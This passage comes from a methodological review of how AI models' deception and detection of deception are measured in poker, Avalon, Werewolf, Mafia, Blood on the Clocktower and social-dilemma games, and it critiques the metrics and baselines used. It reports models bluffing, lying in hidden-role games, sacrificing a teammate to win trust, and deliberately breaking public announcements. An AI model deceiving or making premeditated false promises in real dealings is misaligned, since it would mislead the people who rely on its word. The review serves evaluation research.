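Li and colleagues then built a harness that classifies the model's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far. It uses these to pick relevant advice from a rulebook written by experienced players, and offers the model a short list of reasonable moves. With it, GPT-5.5's loss fell to 5.7 bb/100, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 20.4 to 8.0. Claude Opus 4.7's loss fell to 8.7, but the standard error was 6.4, so this improvement could be luck.

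The researchers also ran the rulebook without a language model, always taking the first move it listed. This lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt. GPT-5.5's loss of 5.7 with the rulebook is therefore a result for the two together. It shows what a company could build with GPT-5.5, but the plain-prompt score better measures the model's own skill.

According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no language model had beaten the program as of June 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller.

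### Mistakes that a fixed opponent doesn't punish

The exploitability of a strategy is how much it loses to an opponent who knows it and plays the best possible response. Provost and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock. This player breaks even on average against a random opponent but can lose every round to one who notices the pattern and plays paper. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to the player it faces, so matches against it don't measure that player's exploitability.

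In the one-bet game, if the opponent always calls half of all pot-sized bets, bluffing with a worthless hand and giving up with it both earn nothing on average. A model that never bluffs would therefore get the same score as one that bluffs with every worthless hand. In full hold'em, bluffing with the wrong hands does lose chips, but a good score against a fixed opponent still isn't evidence that a model bluffs the right amount.

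The models are probably exploitable. Equilibrium play often requires choosing at random between two moves with the same cards, and Provost and colleagues found the models did this much less than GTO Wizard AI. For example, when the opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold whenever GPT-5.3 raised again, and so avoid losing more chips to its best hands.

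Testing how exploitable a model is requires an opponent that adapts. A simple opponent could track how often the model folds to pot-sized bets and start bluffing with every weak hand once the model clearly folds more than half the time. The highest average winnings of any such opponent are a lower bound on the model's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

### Tournaments among models

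In a tournament, the models face opponents that make mistakes, so a model can do well by exploiting those mistakes. The results also depend more on which other players entered, and the effect of luck is harder to remove.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) controlled for luck by reusing deals. Ten models first played 10,000 hands at a ten-seat table, using ten sets of shuffled cards and ten seating plans for each set, so that different models played the same cards from the same positions. New models then played against some of the existing ones, bringing the total to 17 models and 20,000 hands. GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1,132 on TrueSkill, which estimates skill from the finishing order in games with several players. GPT-5.2 cost ten times as much to run as Gemini 3 Flash, which came third.

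Reusing deals lets readers compare how players handled identical cards. In one hand shown by Vals AI, different models held two aces, the best possible start, and their results ranged from losing 72 chips to winning 467. That range reflects both skill and luck, because the opponents also played differently each time. The final order is uncertain for the same reason, and the same model could finish first with one seating plan and go out early with another. GPT-5.1 finished seven places below GPT-5, and Vals AI presents GPT-5.2's first place as a recovery, but some of that fall and rise may have been chance.

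*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tries to measure the separate skills behind a result. Seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Every model started each tournament with $1,000, and the blinds rose every five hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won 14 tournaments and finished $15,730 ahead, while Grok 4 came second with a gain of $3,705. Kimi K2 lost $12,558. Only Claude's gain and Kimi's loss were large enough to rule out breaking even, so the other five models are effectively tied.

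The researchers also scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine skills:

- choosing the size of bets
- bluffing
- reading opponents
- staying steady after bad luck
- adapting over time
- predicting hands and odds
- mixing different moves
- getting facts about the cards right
- adjusting to position at the table

Grok had the best average, at 0.61, and Claude came fifth, at 0.58. Singla and colleagues conclude that a single number such as chips is a poor basis for ranking the models. This doesn't follow from their data, because the average may itself be a poor measure of poker skill. It puts the clear winner fifth and gives all nine skills equal weight, although nothing shows that they matter equally. The scores for adapting and staying steady are also almost the same for every model.

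The bluffing score has particular problems with sample size and with what it rewards. Grok's 0.83, the highest, rests on only six bluffs, while the researchers' own threshold for full confidence is 20. The largest component, worth 40% of the score, is the share of bluffs that made everyone fold. Another rises as bluffs become rarer, so a model can raise its score by bluffing less. After the first shared cards appeared, only 5.5% of Grok's bets and raises were bluffs. In the one-bet game, 25% of half-pot bets should be bluffs. That figure doesn't apply exactly to a table of seven, where more opponents have to fold for a bluff to work, but 5.5% is low enough that Grok may have been bluffing too little.

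Another part of the score comes from a language model that read Grok's reasoning to judge whether each bluff was intentional. Singla and colleagues write that no model from this judge's family played in the tournament, but they identify the judge as GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the players.

Grok 4 came second in this tournament, but against GTO Wizard AI it did no better than a player who always folds. It may be good at beating weak opponents but bad against strong ones. It may also have been lucky in the tournament, and the two tests used different stack sizes and numbers of players. A high tournament finish alone is weak evidence that a model plays poker well.

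Google DeepMind and Kaggle held a heads-up tournament from 2 to 4 February 2026 for the top eight models on their poker leaderboard. According to Kelly, the field narrowed to four models on the second day and two on the third. A knockout is a poor measure of skill. Suppose one model is better than each of the others by 5 bb/100 and every match lasts 1,000 hands. The standard error of a match is then 41 bb/100, so the better model wins about 55% of the time. Its chance of winning three matches in a row is about 16%, compared with 12.5% if the matches were coin tosses. The leaderboard is better evidence of skill than the knockout result, provided it is based on many more hands.

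Another approach is to have each model write a poker-playing program and let the programs compete. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues did this with six-player tables in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, and Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. Programs can play millions of hands with little compute, so luck matters much less. But the result also depends on how well the model writes software, and it doesn't show how the model would play a hand itself.

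### Stated reasoning and actual moves

Models usually explain their moves, but the explanations may not show why a model bet. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models' explanations don't always match their moves. In one example, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a weak hand, a ten and a three, and then raised. The researchers call this mismatch a "knowing–doing gap".

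GPT-4.1-mini scored the written reasoning of five models from 0 to 2 on whether it used game theory, whether its facts were right, and whether the model's move followed from the reasoning. In two simpler versions of poker, the scores for consistency between reasoning and move ranged from 1.53 to 1.88. Scores for factual accuracy were generally lower, and as low as 0.18 for Qwen2.5-3B. Factual errors were therefore a bigger problem for these models than moves that didn't match their reasoning. The scores rest on only 20 pieces of reasoning per model, and all the models are old or small, so the results don't show how large the gap between reasoning and moves is in today's leading models.

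A training experiment in the same work gives a stronger reason for caution, because the model's reasoning came to resemble a professional's much faster than its play did. Lin and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 5,000 examples of professional-style reasoning and then rewarded it for good moves. Its score for using game theory in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, rose from 0.95 to 1.93, above that of OpenAI's o4-mini. Its factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06, and it still lost to a program that plays close to equilibrium.

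Giving the model a poker solver worked better. In 100 games of limit hold'em against a near-equilibrium program, the same base model lost 101 chips on its own and 5 with the solver. As with the rulebook in *PokerSkill*, the improved result shows what the model can do with help, and most of the poker skill came from the solver.

Anyone who uses a model's explanations to count bluffs should check those explanations against the cards and the move. If a model bets on a weak hand and writes that the hand is strong, it may have misread its cards, in which case the bet isn't deceptive.

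### Bluffing while bargaining

In poker, a player bluffs only through bets. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), a test based on a German card game, combines bluffing with auctions and bargaining. Four players collect sets of four matching animals. They buy animals at auction or challenge another player who holds the same kind. The challenger offers money cards face down. The other player can take the money without looking at it and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the players swap the money, and whoever offered more takes the contested animals.

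Some money cards are worth zero, so a player can bluff by offering three cards that look like a payment but are worth nothing. The bluff works only if the opponent accepts, because any counteroffer above zero beats it. Unlike two-player poker, the game also allows deals that help both sides. A player who needs money more than a particular animal can gain by selling it, at the expense of the other two players.

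Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs. They gave every model the rules and told it to maximise its expected score, with no advice on strategy. The table shows some of the players in 98 comparable games. A bluff here is an offer containing only zero cards.

| Player | Games won | Offers that were bluffs | Offers accepted unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
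| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 9% | 36% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 54% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 45% | 7% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 16% | 44% |

How often a player bluffs is a poor guide to how well it does. The most successful language model bluffed less than half as often as TrackerAgent, a program that remembers every card and payment it has seen. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had the lowest rating, bluffed in 26% of its offers, almost as often as TrackerAgent.

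The last column helps explain why. TrackerAgent never accepted an offer unseen, so bluffing against it only made sense when it had no money to counter with. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted 51% of offers and was a much better target. A skilled player should bluff mostly against opponents who tend to accept or can't afford to counter, and a single bluff rate per model doesn't show whether a model does this. Gemini 3 Flash did to some extent, offering zero cards to players without money and large sums to rich players who wanted a valuable animal.

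The bluff statistic also counts zero offers by players who had no money. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent all its money at auction and then, with nothing left to offer, challenged an opponent for a goose. This counts as a bluff, but it looks more like the model failed to check its money. A better measure would count only zero offers by players who could have paid, and report them separately for each opponent.

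TrackerAgent had a higher rating than six of the seven language models. These were inexpensive models on a low reasoning setting, so the result doesn't show that stronger models would lose to it. Unlike in Avalon, the players can't send messages, so they can't make false promises or accuse one another of lying.

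## Measuring deception and its detection with Avalon and similar games

Avalon players deceive mostly by talking, whereas poker players deceive through their bets. An evil player has to explain a failed mission, accuse somebody else and keep the story consistent for the rest of the game, while the good players look for flaws in it. The log records every player's true role, so researchers can check whether each suspicion was correct.

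### Rules and odds of the five-player game

Three players are good and two are evil. One good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are. The other two, called Servants, know only their own roles. The evil players, the Assassin and a Minion, know each other.

There are up to five missions, which need teams of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 players. Each mission goes as follows.

1. A leader proposes a team, and the players discuss it.
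2. Everyone votes openly. If most players approve, the team goes on the mission. Otherwise the next player becomes leader, and after four rejections in a row the fifth team goes without a vote.
3. Each team member secretly plays "success" or "fail". Good players must play success. A single fail sinks the mission, and the table learns how many fails there were but not who played them.

The evil team wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at which player is Merlin, and the evil team still wins if the guess is right. Merlin therefore has to guide the good team without seeming to know too much.

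When three of the five players are good, a random team of two is all good 3 times in 10, because three of the ten possible pairs contain only good players. A random team of three is all good 1 time in 10, because only one of the ten possible trios contains only good players. The Assassin chooses among the three good players, so a random guess at Merlin is right 1 time in 3.

A good leader can beat these odds just by joining the team. If the leader picks the other members at random, a team of two is all good half the time, and a team of three 1 time in 6. This affects how to read published comparisons with chance. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play The Resistance, the simpler game from which Avalon derives. When leading as good players, the three GPT models proposed a team with an evil player 43 to 53% of the time, compared with 79% for random teams. Some of that gap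 may come only from leaders picking themselves.

### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it mainly reflects | Baseline with five players |
|---|---|---|
| All-good teams proposed by a Servant | Detection | 1/2 for two players, 1/6 for three, if the leader joins |
| A Servant's approval rate for all-good teams, minus its rate for other teams | Detection | 0 |
| Servant names both evil players | Detection | 1/6 |
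| Assassin names Merlin | Detection by the Assassin, concealment by Merlin | 1/3 |
| Evil player on an early mission plays success | Patience in deceiving | None; compare models |
| Win rate as evil | Both teams' play, and the rules | Measure it with simple programs |

The second row uses a difference because a player who approves every team will also approve every all-good team. Merlin's votes need a separate count because Merlin already knows who is evil and may approve a bad team to hide that knowledge. Servants may also vote tactically, so it helps to ask each of them privately after every mission whom they suspect.

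Models can be worse than chance at identifying deceivers. In Werewolf, the villagers vote each day on whom to eliminate, and in He and colleagues' version, random votes would hit a werewolf 43% of the time. GPT-5-mini's votes hit one 77% of the time, but the very small model Qwen3-1.7B's did so only 16% of the time. A rate that far below chance may mean that the werewolves were steering its votes.

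The timing of sabotage shows how well an evil player plans. Evil players need only three failed missions to win, so they can let two succeed to earn trust. Early sabotage is also risky, because on a team of two, an innocent partner knows who played the fail. When both evil players are on a mission, one fail is enough to sink it, and a second only reveals that there are two of them. GPT-5-mini made this mistake when He and colleagues had it write itself a strategy guide. The guide's instructions were for evil players to fail every mission they were both on, and they won 2% of their games with it, compared with 33% without.

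An analyst who counts early successes should include only games in which an evil player was on the mission, because otherwise the count also depends on whom the leader picked.

None of these measures counts individual lies, which requires someone to label each statement. They also measure skill rather than disposition.

### Evil wins that owe little to deception

The evil team's win rate is the most commonly reported result in this literature and the hardest to interpret. Light and colleagues ran 1,000 games between simple programs that considered only mission results and ignored discussion and votes. The evil team won 61.8% of these games without persuading anyone. It won 42.7% through failed missions. In the other 57.3%, the Assassin guessed at random and was right a third of the time, which gave evil another 19.1%.

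*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) explains that Avalon's rules favour the evil players, who know each other from the start, while the good players have to work from a few votes and mission results. It therefore reports a separate win rate for each role, with GPT-5.4 as the opponent throughout.

Light and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 play the Assassin, while programs made the other players' decisions and a language model wrote their dialogue. GPT-3.5 won 66.7% of 30 games, slightly more than the program it replaced, but the margin of error is about 17 points. It won every one of those games by naming Merlin, never through failed missions. Light and colleagues suspect that the models gave away their identities as soon as they started to talk. If so, the wins owe more to Merlin's failure to hide its role than to the Assassin's own concealment.

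As a Servant, GPT-3.5 sorted players into good and evil with 76.0% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for the program. Calling everyone good would score 60% over all five players. But GPT-3.5 won only 22.2% of its games, while the program won 38.2%. GPT-3.5 was apparently no worse at identifying evil players, but it didn't use that knowledge to vote and choose teams well. From its win rate alone, it would have seemed bad at detection.

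When GPT-3.5 played all five seats in Avalon, evil won 83.3% of 60 games. This win rate is weak evidence of skill at lying, because the transcripts show that evil players often revealed themselves. One Minion told the table that the proposed team was a good choice for Evil. The good team completed three missions in 31 of the games, and in 21 of those the Assassin then correctly identified Merlin, about twice the rate expected by chance.

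These models are very old, and current ones rarely make such blunders. But the difficulty remains with any pair of models, because the evil team wins more often if either it lies better or the good team is worse at noticing lies.

### Crossing every evil team with every good team

The remedy is to have every model's evil team play every model's good team. In the invented example below, each cell shows the evil team's win rate.

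| | Good team: model X | Good team: model Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Evil team: model X** | 50% | 80% |
| **Evil team: model Y** | 40% | 70% |

In the full table, X looks like the better deceiver because its evil team wins 10 percentage points more often than Y's against either good team. If each model played only copies of itself, Y would look better, since evil would win 70% of Y's games and 50% of X's. Y's evil team wins more of those games because Y's good team is 30 points easier to beat than X's.

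He and colleagues used this design for six hidden-role games, including The Resistance and Werewolf. One model filled every seat on a team, each pair of models met equally often in both assignments of sides, and each model received a separate rating for each side. In The Resistance, GPT-5-mini and the small model Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same rating as the evil team, 1076 and 1050. As the good team, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of all ten models, 1296, and Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest, 603. The two models differed almost entirely in how they played the good side, which a single rating would have hidden. Each of these ratings is based on only 27 games, but a gap of nearly 700 points is far too big to be luck.

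Measuring a model's win rate precisely takes many games. With ten models and ten games per pairing, each model plays 100 games on each side, and the margin of error on its win rate is still about 10 percentage points. Spreading those games over many opponents is better than playing one opponent 100 times, because a model may be unusually good at fooling one model family.

Even pairing every model as the evil team with every model as the good team doesn't completely separate deception from detection in Avalon, because the evil team also has to identify Merlin and the good team also has to hide Merlin's identity. Reporting evil's wins through failed missions separately from its wins through the final guess removes much of this overlap.

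Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, avoided the problem by cutting Mafia down to three speaking players. The mafioso lies, a detective knows who the mafioso is and says so, and a villager who knows nothing effectively decides the game by voting for one of them. Ten models played these roles in 140 combinations, with 100 games of each. Costa and Vicente then fitted the formula

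ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*)

where *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, *m* is how convincing a model is as the mafioso, *d* is how convincing it is as the detective, and *v* is how strongly it responds, as the villager, to the difference. If *m* − *d* is −1, the mafioso wins 50% of games when *v* is 0, 27% when *v* is 1 and 12% when *v* is 2. Three numbers per model are then enough to predict all 1,000 possible combinations.

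Costa and Vicente call *v* detection, but it measures how much the more convincing speaker sways the villager. A high *v* helps only when that speaker is the detective. If the mafioso is more convincing, *m* − *d* is positive and a higher *v* makes the villager wrong more often.

The formula also predicts only modestly better than a constant guess. The mafioso won 35% of games overall, and by the study's own figures, guessing 35% every time would give a squared error about a third larger than the formula's on combinations left out of the fitting. The formula's error was 77% lower than that of guessing 50% every time, but 50% is well above the mafioso's actual win rate.

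The raw accuracy figures are easier to interpret. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in 85.7% of games and Claude Sonnet 4 in 50.6%, no better than a coin toss, although Sonnet was generally the more capable model. Detectives won 7 percentage points more often when they spoke last, and mafiosos 6 points more often, so such tests should shuffle the speaking order.

### Planned deception in Blood on the Clocktower

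Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but longer and more complicated. Each player has a special power. The Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone every night, and the players vote every day on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Unlike the Avalon harnesses described above, Patel's harness lets players whisper to one another, so the evil team can plan its lies in private.

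In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power didn't require it to stay alive, whispered to the Demon that it was "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did, and the good players executed the teammate. A good player with the power to learn an executed player's role then truthfully announced that the teammate had been evil. The good team therefore believed both the Demon's clue and its claim to be the Investigator. The Demon became the most trusted player and survived until evil won.

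The good team had accurate evidence but wrongly assumed that evil players would never sacrifice one of their own. A measure such as "share of votes against evil players" would not capture this mistake, because the vote to execute the teammate counts as correct. Patel chose this game because it was striking, so it shows that current models can carry out such a plan but not how often they do.

The rankings, from 386 games with one model on each team, put GPT-6 Astra about 430 rating points above Claude Opus 4.6, which came out seven months earlier. With that gap, Astra should win about 92% of games between them. Patel attributes the improvement to better coherence over long games, teamwork and strategic reasoning. That is plausible, but an overall rating can't show how much of the gap comes from Astra lying better and how much from catching more lies.

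A separate hobby project on the same game, Clocktower Radio, does publish results for each side. Its *How It Works* page explains that each match consists of two games with the same roles, and that the two models swap teams for the second. In a May 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort had won 38% of its games on the evil team and 59% on the good team, while DeepSeek V3.2 had won 37% and 13%. Someone who saw only the evil win rates would think the two models were equally skilled. The models met different opponents and played only about 30 matches each, but chance can't plausibly explain the 46-point difference in their win rates on the good team.

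Good won 60% of all 1,322 games on that site, whereas evil won most of the Avalon games described above. A 50% win rate as evil is therefore above average on that site but below average in those Avalon games, so each game needs its own baseline.

### Avalon with memory of earlier games

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) tested whether language models that play Avalon together repeatedly learn one another's habits, as people do. GPT-5.1 played every seat in all 188 games. In most games, the players learned everyone's role at the end and wrote notes on one another, which they saw in later games. Players received new roles each game.

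In the longest run, the same five named players played 50 games. After 20 games, Ellawela counted how often the notes described each player with words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable". Alice and Diana had the most of these descriptions, and Bob and Eve had the fewest. In the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana together got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. Excluding places that leaders gave themselves, the difference was 38%.

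This is good evidence that the notes mattered to the players, who cited earlier games 105 times in their discussions. The evidence that a good reputation generally gets a player picked for teams is weaker, because it compares only two players with two others in one group. Reputation also partly reflected which roles players happened to be dealt. The notes described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil, so a player who was good more often in the first 20 games would receive more praise. The count of team places also doesn't adjust for roles in the later games, and good players may get picked more often whatever their reputation.

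The trust was also not well founded. The rules dealt roles at random, so a player's reputation was no evidence of which side that player was on now. Bob made this point in game 35, warning that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". A stronger test would run many groups and swap the names in the notes halfway through. If team places then changed to match the swapped names, the notes would be the cause.

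Memory may have helped the good side overall. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, evil won 40 games with memory and 48 without, but the difference could be due to chance.

Ellawela's other main result is that evil players delayed sabotage more often at higher reasoning effort. They let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. The 76 games come mostly from other parts of the study, which differed in more than reasoning effort. The remaining six appear to be low-effort games from the same experiment as the 12, since the other parts contain only 70 five-player games.

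Those six games are the fairer comparison, and evil players let early missions succeed in none of them. If the games were independent, a split of 9 in 12 against 0 in 6 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the players remembered earlier games, so they could reuse or copy a trick that had worked. Low-effort players also used the strategy in 27 of the 70 other games, so its frequency evidently varies for reasons besides effort. The strategy was also slightly less common at high effort (4 of 6 games) than at medium (5 of 6).

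Clocktower Radio offers a rough check with other models. Its leaderboard lists four of them at both low and medium reasoning effort. Three won more often as evil at medium effort, including GPT-5.2, which rose from 44% to 63%. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 36% to 30%. The same three also won more often as good, so more reasoning may improve play in general, including deception.

### Scoring decisions one at a time

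Researchers can test detection alone by showing every model the same games, with no live opponent. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses games from a simplified Avalon without Merlin. After reading a game, the model names the two evil players among four candidates, which a random guess gets right 1 time in 6. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 18 of 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. All four did far better than chance, but 25 games are too few to rank them.

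Language models following assigned tactics wrote nearly all the dialogue in these games, which limits what the scores show. Saad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar games, and it matched Opus's score of 18 out of 25. On 20 games played by people, it named exactly the right players only 35% of the time. Without training, it had scored 20% or 40% on them, depending on the prompt. Much of what it learned was probably how language models write evil characters.

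Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) based their test in *Beyond Survival* on human play instead. They transcribed more than 80 games from a televised Werewolf show and picked the best player on the winning side of each. At key moments, a model receives the public information that this player had and must decide how to vote and who the opponents are. Song and colleagues argue that win rates hide individual skill, since a player with strong teammates may win despite poor decisions, so they score each decision. In Kaggle's Werewolf, by contrast, models play complete games as both villagers and werewolves (*Game Arena*, 2026).

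DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the best human player's vote most often, 78% of the time, while GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents, with 62% accuracy. Scores on the two tasks can differ because a vote isn't always a sincere accusation. If that player was a werewolf, the vote may have been meant to deceive, and matching it doesn't show that the model worked out anyone's role.

Song and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about what the player should say or do next. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 72%, and the next model scored 61%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped to write the questions and the wrong answers, which may have given it an advantage. Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's 32% as close to random, but each question has nine options, so random guessing would score about 11%.

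In a further experiment, replacing the players' speeches with neutral summaries raised decision scores by about 7% in relative terms for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, but by only about 1% for GPT-5. This suggests that persuasive wording had been misleading the first two models.

One expert's choice is an imperfect standard for the correct vote, because several votes may be equally sensible and the winning side's best player can be lucky. A researcher could reduce this problem by showing each position to several strong players and accepting any vote that a good share of them would make.

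## Counting deceptive acts instead of wins

A player can win a game without lying. The simple Avalon programs that ignored all discussion still won most of their games as the evil team. Players can also lie and gain nothing, as *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick played the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which every player loses 5 points unless at least one volunteers. In the first round of 20 matches, 98 of the 100 players announced that they would volunteer, but none did, so they all lost 5 points.

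Win rates would miss Llama's false announcements. Counting the deceptive acts themselves would catch them, but it needs a rule for recognising one.

### What makes an act deceptive

A deceptive act is a statement or move meant to make another player believe something false. To label an act deceptive, an analyst has to show that it was misleading, that the player knew this, and that the false belief would serve one of the player's aims.

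A true statement can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. An evil player in Avalon can mislead in the same way by truthfully saying that it played "success" on the first mission. A false statement may also be an honest mistake, as when a model playing poker misreads its cards.

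It is easiest to establish that a player knew its statement was false when the statement is about something in the player's own prompt, such as its role or cards. For example, a reader can tell from the log that a werewolf claiming to be a villager knows the claim is false, but not whether a villager who wrongly accuses another villager believes the accusation.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a behavioural test for the aim. In its example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the army knows which. The army defends or retreats, and an enemy who sees this decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy stays away, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

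A weak army that retreats reveals its weakness and gets 1 point. If it defends, the enemy takes it for a strong one and stays away, and the army gets 2 points. If the enemy were going to stay away anyway, the weak army would do better to retreat, for 3 points. It defends only because of the effect on the enemy, which is the evidence that it means to mislead.

Researchers could run a similar check on a language model by stating in a second version of the prompt that the other player has already moved. If the model stops making the false statement, it was probably trying to influence that player. If it still makes the statement, it may be confused.

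Some definitions of deception don't require intention. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception by whether a signal causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. With these definitions, an analyst doesn't have to guess at a model's intentions, but they leave out lies that nobody believes. It makes sense to count these lies too, by recording attempts and successes separately.

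### Plan, announcement and action

Shi and colleagues' method makes much of this checkable by program. Each round goes as follows.

1. Each player privately writes down the action it intends to take, what it will announce, and how it will react to the others.
2. The players publicly announce their intended actions in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier announcements.
3. Each player privately chooses its real action. The rules impose no penalty for breaking an announcement.
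4. The players see all the results and rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings appear in the next round's planning prompt.

A player breaks its announcement if it acts differently from what it announced. Also checking whether the announcement matched the player's plan gives four categories. The invented log below is from a public goods game in which each player can contribute 0 to 5 tokens.

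| Entry | Plan | Announcement | Action | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fully honest |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Premeditated deception |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Intended deception, not carried out |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Impulsive deviation |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Premeditated deception |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Unclear |

The premeditation rate is

(broken announcements that also differed from the plan) / (all broken announcements)

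Entries 2, 4, 5 and 6 are broken announcements. In three of these four, the announcement also differed from the plan, so the rate is 75%. But Shi and colleagues also write that a deviation isn't premeditated if the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement. That would exclude entry 6 and lower the rate to 50%. The two rules can give different rates only in games with more than two possible actions, so anyone reusing the method in such games should state which rule they use.

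The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, with five players and ten rounds per match. It had 126 conditions, 18 with uniform groups and 108 with mixed ones, and ran 20 matches in each. The roughly 504,000 model calls cost an estimated $1,685. The table shows the share of announcements that players broke in the uniform groups, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

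| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% (none broken) | 25.0% (75%) |

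Across all the uniform groups, about 79% of broken announcements were premeditated. The prompts probably raised this figure. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the player would do and what it would announce, which suggests that the two might differ, and the final prompt included a reminder of the player's plan. Every prompt also included an instruction to maximise the player's own outcome, so the results show how the models behave under that instruction, not by default.

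How often a model deceives depends heavily on the game. In Weakest Link, each player's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so a player who promises high effort but makes little lowers its own reward as well as everyone else's. Claude always made the effort it had announced in this game, and all five players earned the maximum of 5 points in every round.

### Broken announcements that harm nobody

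In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive meal is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. But a diner who switches to the expensive meal gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only 6/5 = 1.2 more, so a selfish diner always orders it.

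In this game, the Llama and GPT players almost always ordered a different meal from the one they had announced. The GPT players announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. The Llama players did the reverse and earned 2.99 each. Their orders were cooperative even though their announcements were false.

It isn't clear that GPT deceived anyone either. GPT players gave one another an average trust score of 1.17, where 1 means a player will definitely lie or defect, so they probably weren't misled by one another's announcements. After the first round or two, the announcements may have been failed attempts at deception or just a habit.

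Honest announcements don't imply cooperation, so a falling deception count needs to be read alongside the payoffs. In Claude's groups, broken announcements fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, but the payoff stayed at about 2.00 because the players kept ordering the expensive meal and simply began announcing it. In the public goods game, GPT and Claude both started by breaking almost every announcement and ended by keeping more than 90% of them. GPT's payoff stayed close to the 5.00 that players get when nobody contributes, while Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 for full cooperation.

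The same research group proposes a way to sort broken promises by their effects in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A broken promise is

- win-win if the player gains and the group doesn't lose
- selfish if the player gains and the group loses
- altruistic if the group gains and the player doesn't
- sabotaging if neither gains

Nine models played one-round versions of the six games. They broke 56.6% of their promises on average, from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took win-win deviations 73% of the time when these were available and selfish deviations 38% of the time, a difference that a single lying rate would hide.

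However, the researchers assigned the promises. In each prompt, they told the model that it had announced a certain action and asked what it would really do to maximise its payoff. Breaking an assigned promise is weak evidence about whether a model would keep a promise it chose to make.

The categories are also based on the assumption that the other players will do what they announced. When all five Llamas announced the expensive meal, one that ordered the cheap meal counted as altruistic, because its payoff would have fallen from 2 to −1.8 and the group's total would have risen from 10 to 11 if the others had ordered as announced. But the others ordered the cheap meal too, so it lost nothing. An analyst should calculate the effects twice, once from the announcements and once from the actual moves.

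### Models that read announcements differently

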